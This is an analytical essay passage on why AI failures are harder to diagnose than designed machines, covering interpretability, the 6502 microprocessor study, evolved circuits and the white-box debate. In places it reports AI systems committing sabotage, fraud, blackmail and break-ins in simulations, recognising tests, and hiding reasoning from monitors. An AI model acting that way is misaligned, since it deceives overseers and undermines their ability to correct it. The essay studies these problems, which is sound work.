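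People who favour learning by trial and error answer that developers can learn from smaller failures first. Belrose's argument that there will be many tries depends on this and on AI improving gradually. Lynch and colleagues treat the sabotage and fraud in their simulations as early warnings, which developers can study before they give agents more authority. Aviation offers some support. Koopman points out that flying would never have become so safe if engineers had waited for crashes before fixing problems. He wants companies to act on an unusual event the first time they see it, even if nobody was hurt.

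This answer is persuasive when the small failure and the large one have the same cause. An agent that deletes a test folder without checking may well delete a company's records for the same reason. It is less persuasive for a model that would misbehave only when it had enough power to avoid correction, because it might never produce a smaller failure to learn from. Simulations could reveal the problem earlier, but only if the model behaved in them as it would in reality. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

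Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict which new failures the next generation of models will have. Researchers could test the forecaster on past generations by giving it only what developers knew at the time and comparing its predictions with the failures that later appeared.

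## What engineers know from the design, and whether inspection can replace it

New failures are easier to predict in a machine that people designed, because its engineers know what each part is for, how the parts combine and within what limits they should work. Nobody knows this about the weights of a language model, so investigators have to recover what they can by inspecting the network and rerunning it.

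### What the design tells an investigator

An investigator can use an aircraft's drawings to quickly make a short list of candidate causes. If the rudder moves the wrong way, the fault may be in the pedals, the linkage or the hydraulic unit, but not in the galley ovens, because nothing connects them to the rudder. A language model has no such drawings, and because all its layers share the residual stream, almost any component could have contributed to the hypothetical agent's decision to delete the backup.

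Activation patching can shorten the list. A model with 80 layers that reads 2,000 tokens has 160,000 places to patch. An investigator who patches blocks of ten layers and 100 tokens needs 160 trials to find the blocks that matter most, and up to 1,000 more to search inside one of them. But the result is a list of places, such as layer 52 at the folder's name, whereas the engineers who suspected the Boeing 737's rudder unit had a list of possible faults and could work out how each might arise and what it would do.

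The design also provides a standard of correct behaviour for each part. De Havilland had calculated a stress for the Comet's window corners, so engineers could see that the measured stress was too high. But nobody can look up the correct value of an activation in a neural network. Investigators can compare it with the same activation in a run that went well, but thousands of activations will differ between any two runs, most of them harmlessly. A developer can specify how the whole model should behave, such as asking before it deletes a backup, but can't derive from this what any one component should compute.

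Unlike the weights, the software that runs them can be checked against a standard, because people wrote it to do particular arithmetic. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers could tell that their method of finding the most probable tokens was faulty because they knew what the right answer was.

Engineers can also use the design to predict what will happen in untested conditions. If they know the thickness of a panel and the strength of its alloy, they can calculate its stress under a new load, and they know roughly where the calculation stops being valid. They can be badly wrong, as the Comet's designers were about fatigue. Researchers who study a language model can replace some of these predictions with trials, because the model is easy to rerun. But OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, and says that a central research question is how well test results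 carry over to unfamiliar situations. For example, an agent that left 3,000 differently named folders alone in tests might still overwrite a database.

The value of design knowledge is easiest to see in ordinary software, which is as easy to copy, rerun and alter as a neural network. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes expects that if the core program of the Linux operating system reliably does something odd, the people who work on its source code will quickly find a satisfying explanation, often within minutes. Some software does fail for years even though anyone can inspect its source code, but Byrnes thinks such bugs make good stories partly because they are rare. Linux and neural networks are both fully accessible, so access can't explain why Linux is easier to understand.

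### A microprocessor studied without its design

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what researchers could learn about a machine if they had complete access to it but ignored its design. They studied the MOS 6502 processor as if it were a brain, using standard methods from neuroscience. The 6502 ran the Apple I computer, and a near-identical version ran Atari's early games console.

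Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. That team's simulation is accurate enough to run the original games. It calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording could therefore record everything without noise, consult a complete wiring diagram and damage any part of a copy, which are most of the advantages Olah lists for artificial networks.

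They also knew what a good explanation would look like, because universities teach it to undergraduates. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. Decoding switches on the circuits that carry out the instruction, for example by adding the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

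Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulation was too slow to play the games on, so the researchers studied only the first ten seconds of each game as it started up.

In the best-known experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip still produced the game's first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two of them and 186 for only one. (These published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

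The experiment correctly identified the transistors each game needed to start. Those transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, and no transistor is specialised for a game. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might wrongly conclude that it contained Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

Jonas and Kording had similar trouble with their other analyses:

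| Analysis | What it seemed to show | Why that was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | The chip has several types of transistor | It has only one physical type, although some groups did share a role, such as storing a bit |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors are tuned to particular levels of brightness | None of the five examples was directly related to the pixel's brightness |
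| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Transistors act almost independently, because most pairs were only weakly correlated | Assuming independence gave very poor predictions of how many were active together |
| Averaging activity within regions of the chip | Regions have their own rhythms, as in a brain | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps to predict another (Granger causality) | Two parts of the decoder communicate in Donkey Kong, and the accumulator, a store for results, doesn't affect the registers in Pitfall | The parts of the decoder work independently, and the accumulator does affect the registers |
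| Reducing all the activity to six underlying patterns | Some patterns match the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but finding them revealed little about how the chip processes information |

The Granger analysis also produced some correct findings, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator. But Jonas and Kording could separate these from the false ones only because they knew how the chip worked. They concluded that even unlimited data is not enough to understand a system like this.

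Better statistics would not have solved the problem, because disabling a "Donkey Kong transistor" does stop Donkey Kong every time. Statistical errors are a separate danger, which Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues illustrate in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) with an experiment from 2009. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent responses in its brain, because their analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers risk similar errors, since many of their methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. To catch such errors, they recommend stating the uncertainty of each explanation and testing it against explicit alternatives.

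### Objections to the microprocessor study

The games were a poor choice of task because each one uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording point out that disabling transistors would have revealed more about what the transistors do if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They kept the games because neuroscientists can't usually isolate one kind of computation in a brain. People who study language models have much more control, since they can write two prompts that differ in a single word.

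Disabling transistors one at a time can also miss the role of any part that has a backup. Testing every pair would reveal some of these roles, but there are about 6.2 million pairs, and 7.2 billion combinations of three. Disabling larger blocks would be more practical. Jonas and Kording accept that removing an entire graphics chip, for example, might show roughly which functions depend on it, but they don't count that as understanding.

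An informed guess might have led to much better results. Researchers who knew that processors contain adders could look for one. This is an objection to the study's pessimism, but it also confirms that design knowledge matters, even when it comes from other processors. Researchers are slowly building up similar knowledge about language models. For instance, they know that many models have attention heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, so they can look for such heads in a new model.

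The comparison with a neural network is imperfect too. The instructions for Donkey Kong were in the game's program, which the chip read from outside, so it would have been surprising to find a transistor devoted to the game. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, and some of its components may be specialised. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature, for example, controlled a recognisable kind of behaviour. In other respects the chip should have been much easier to understand than a language model, since it had only a few thousand parts, all of one type.

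Jonas and Kording also set a higher standard than an accident investigator needs to meet. Suppose a real 6502 failed to start Space Invaders but ran the other two games. If the fault was a single transistor stuck on, Jonas and Kording's results would reduce the candidates from 3,510 to fewer than 186, even if nobody knew what any of the transistors did. Engineers who test chips use tables of such results, called fault dictionaries. But even with complete access, Jonas and Kording could fill in their table only for the kind of damage and the three games they tried, and they think its results are unlikely to apply to other games.

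### A complete description of a network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people in the field understand every line. After training, these people also have every weight and can calculate any activation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody they know can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its weights and arithmetic.

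They suspect that no short explanation exists. A player who follows three rules will never lose at noughts and crosses, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, despite the many books written about it. Researchers have compressed networks that recognise photographs, but it is hard to get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't read the compressed versions either.

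Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the world the networks learn about. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. Nobody could deduce such facts from a general principle, so any system that knows millions of them has to store them somehow, and a full account of it will be long as a result.

This is a good argument against expecting a short account of everything a network does, but an account of one decision might still be short. An investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a folder doesn't need to know what the model has learned about unrelated subjects.

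Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following every atom, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar intermediate description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording doubt this will work for complex abilities, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique and shaped by a lifetime of experience. They accept that simplified models can be useful for narrower purposes, such as predicting eye movements.

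They recommend studying how a network learns instead. The network's layout, training objective and weight-update rule are short enough to understand, and they are more useful than the finished weights to anyone who wants to build a different system. People designed these things, so AI developers have design-level understanding of the training procedure but not of the trained network.

Anthropic used its knowledge of the training procedure when it traced its models' blackmail largely to a gap in their safety training. But knowing the procedure is often not enough to predict its results. Researchers understood gradient descent long before 2025, yet they couldn't have predicted emergent misalignment from its equations.

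### Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit

Aircraft, unlike neural networks, are both physical and designed, so either difference might explain why aircraft failures are easier to diagnose. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex produced an electronic circuit that nobody had designed, which helps to separate the two explanations.

Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, and he used a chip whose cells a computer could rewire. The computer began with 50 random arrangements, tried each on the real chip and measured how well its output separated the two tones. It then combined and randomly altered the better arrangements to make new ones, and repeated the process for thousands of generations. The circuit could use only 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells and had no clock, the regular signal that designers normally use to keep the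 parts of a digital circuit in step. The process eventually produced a circuit that gave a high voltage for one tone and a low voltage for the other.

Thompson had a complete record of the arrangement and could alter any cell and run the circuit again. He could fix many of the cells at a constant value without affecting the circuit's performance, but some of the cells that mattered had no connection through which they could influence the output. The circuit worked less well when he loaded the same arrangement into a different part of the chip, and it was reliable only over a range of about 10°C, similar to the range in which it had evolved. Thompson and a colleague, Paul Layzell, later explained much of how it worked, but they couldn't identify the physical effect on which its timing depended.

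This circuit was hard to explain even though it was physical, small and fully accessible. Linux is much larger and isn't a physical machine, but its developers can usually explain what it does. The comparison suggests that a system's design matters more to explaining it than whether it is physical, though two examples can't settle the question.

Designers make machines easier to explain by limiting how the parts can affect one another. In a conventional digital circuit, each wire counts as either on or off, and the clock gives every signal time to settle before the next step. Engineers can then ignore most of the underlying physics. Thompson's procedure rewarded only the right output, so it could use any physical effect that helped. Training a neural network similarly rewards results and does little to keep the network's parts separate.

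A neural network has one advantage over Thompson's circuit. Thompson had to consider influences that were missing from his record of the circuit. An investigator who has everything needed to rerun a network exactly has a complete record, because stray electrical effects cannot influence a correctly working system. Working out what that record means is still difficult.

Thompson could also find the temperature limits of his circuit by heating and cooling it. Nobody had written these limits down, but temperature was an obvious condition to test. A language model may also be unreliable in conditions absent from its training, but there are far more conditions to test, and nobody has a list of the ones that matter.

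### The dispute over "white boxes"

Belrose and Pope call neural networks white boxes and their critics object, but the two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes hopes everyone will accept that researchers can view all of a language model's weights and activations and adjust the weights by gradient descent, and that nobody can do this even with a mouse's brain. Byrnes adds that neither this access nor the difficulty of explaining a model's answers is by itself a reason for optimism or pessimism. Byrnes would prefer to drop the terms "white box" and "black box" because different fields use them differently.

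Byrnes disagrees with Belrose's claim, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, that analysing a network requires almost no resources. In a discussion under that essay, Byrnes compared this to walking past a dumpster that contains a suitcase full of money. Anyone can take the suitcase for free, but only if they know it is there. Byrnes also imagined giving a software engineer a terabyte of compiled code, which computers can run but people find hard to read. The engineer could examine every bit, but Byrnes expects most engineers would still call the program closer to a black box.

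Belrose conceded that inspecting a network takes some effort, but said it takes far less than it would if researchers had to open a skull. The comparison with brains is correct, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's question about how hard networks are to analyse. Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, was also pessimistic about efforts to explain models circuit by circuit.

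Belrose's case depends much more on gradient descent, which developers can run very cheaply. Belrose thinks this can align models well enough, with interpretability as "icing on the cake". A programmer would have to analyse a terabyte of compiled code before changing what it does, but a developer can fine-tune a trillion weights without analysing them. If the developer worries that the old behaviour survives underneath, Belrose suggests training a new network from scratch on text generated by the fine-tuned model.

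Pope was even more explicit in replying to Nate Soares, who had objected that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding them. Pope said this missed the point, because the white-box argument was about methods that use a network's internals to change its behaviour and had almost nothing to do with explaining networks. He said these methods work even if the person using them has no idea how the network functions.

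Byrnes answers that being easy to change is different from being easy to understand. A box with many knobs is still a black box if nobody knows what is inside. A simple thermostat with a broken dial can't be adjusted, but anyone can understand it after a 30-second explanation. Byrnes would accept calling a network a black box with accessible gradients, but doubts that those gradients are enough to make AI safe.

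Gradient descent can reduce a fault only if the developer has examples or tests that reveal it, and finding those is often the purpose of an investigation after an accident. One of the essay's critics also pointed out that many behaviours can fit the same training data, and the developer wants only some of them. Pope's own later study of Llama 3 found that edits can also change unrelated behaviour.

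Belrose and Pope argue that gradient descent would remove even a secret plan to harm people, because it could reuse that part of the network for something that improves performance. Byrnes objects that people can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains don't necessarily overwrite it. Belrose asks why anyone should expect the brain's reward system to remove every secret desire, and how Byrnes knows it isn't doing so. Byrnes guesses that brains change desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent, so the example is weak evidence about language models.

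A stronger reason for doubt is that gradient descent responds only to what affects the training score, so it does not directly remove a tendency that has no effect on any training example. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, still misbehaved in situations far from the scenarios it had trained on.

The remaining disagreement is about future AI. Byrnes grants that many of the optimistic claims seem plausible for systems trained like current language models. But he expects the most powerful systems to learn more like brains, and thinks that evidence from language models would then be of little use. Belrose disputes this. Sam Marks, commenting under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, also accepted that access to a network's internals is a real advantage, but wasn't sure whether Belrose and Pope meant their claims to cover systems much smarter than any human.

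### Anthropic's change of priorities

For several years, many interpretability researchers hoped to recover something like a design from the finished network. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), an overview for general readers, describes how they lost confidence that they could. In 2023 they began to find combinations of neurons that seemed to represent single ideas, including one for God. On closer inspection, that combination could also be active for any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or for text with no apparent connection to religion. Different teams mapping the same model got different results.

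Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that its interpretability team moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks in 2025. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress by performance on practical tasks. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presented the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One of the projects that influenced him was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

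Anthropic announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Success would have come close to giving the team what engineers know from a design, but a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does basic science, and is also studying how models think at more than one level of detail.

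Accident investigation is one reason for the change. Lindsey reports a growing need to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour and explain them to the public, as Anthropic tried to do after Claude's break-ins. Investigators often have to find out what a model was thinking or what in its situation influenced its decision, which Lindsey considers natural questions for interpretability.

Investigators may also learn less from what newer models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already monitors its models in everyday use by building on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

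### Partial understanding and AI investigators

A partial explanation can be enough, even if it leaves billions of weights unexplained, as long as it makes correct predictions about the cases that matter. An investigator who thinks an agent deletes folders because it takes "old" to mean "unwanted" can predict what it will do with 100 new folder names and then test those predictions.

It is hard to know how far such an explanation applies. Even if all 100 predictions are correct, the explanation could fail for about 3% of similar names, and the tests don't cover databases or email. An engineer can often tell from the design which new conditions would invalidate a calculation, but an investigator with a partial account of a network has to guess which conditions to test, or test a great many.

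AI systems could do much of this work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists automating interpretability research among the field's unsolved problems. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a future AI might understand networks that people never can. Their argument about compression would apply less to an AI, which could use an explanation too long for any person to read.

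People would then have to decide whether to trust an explanation they couldn't follow. They could ask the AI to predict the results of experiments before running them, which is a fair test of whether it understands the network. Current systems have had mixed results. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, tools for reading activations didn't help AI agents predict how a change to a prompt would affect a model. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation accepted the agents' own view of events too readily.

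Soares expects that researchers could eventually understand networks well enough to align them. But once they could see how a network works, they would probably also see where it is inefficient. This worries Soares because he expects them to use that knowledge to build more capable systems before they know how to make those systems safe.
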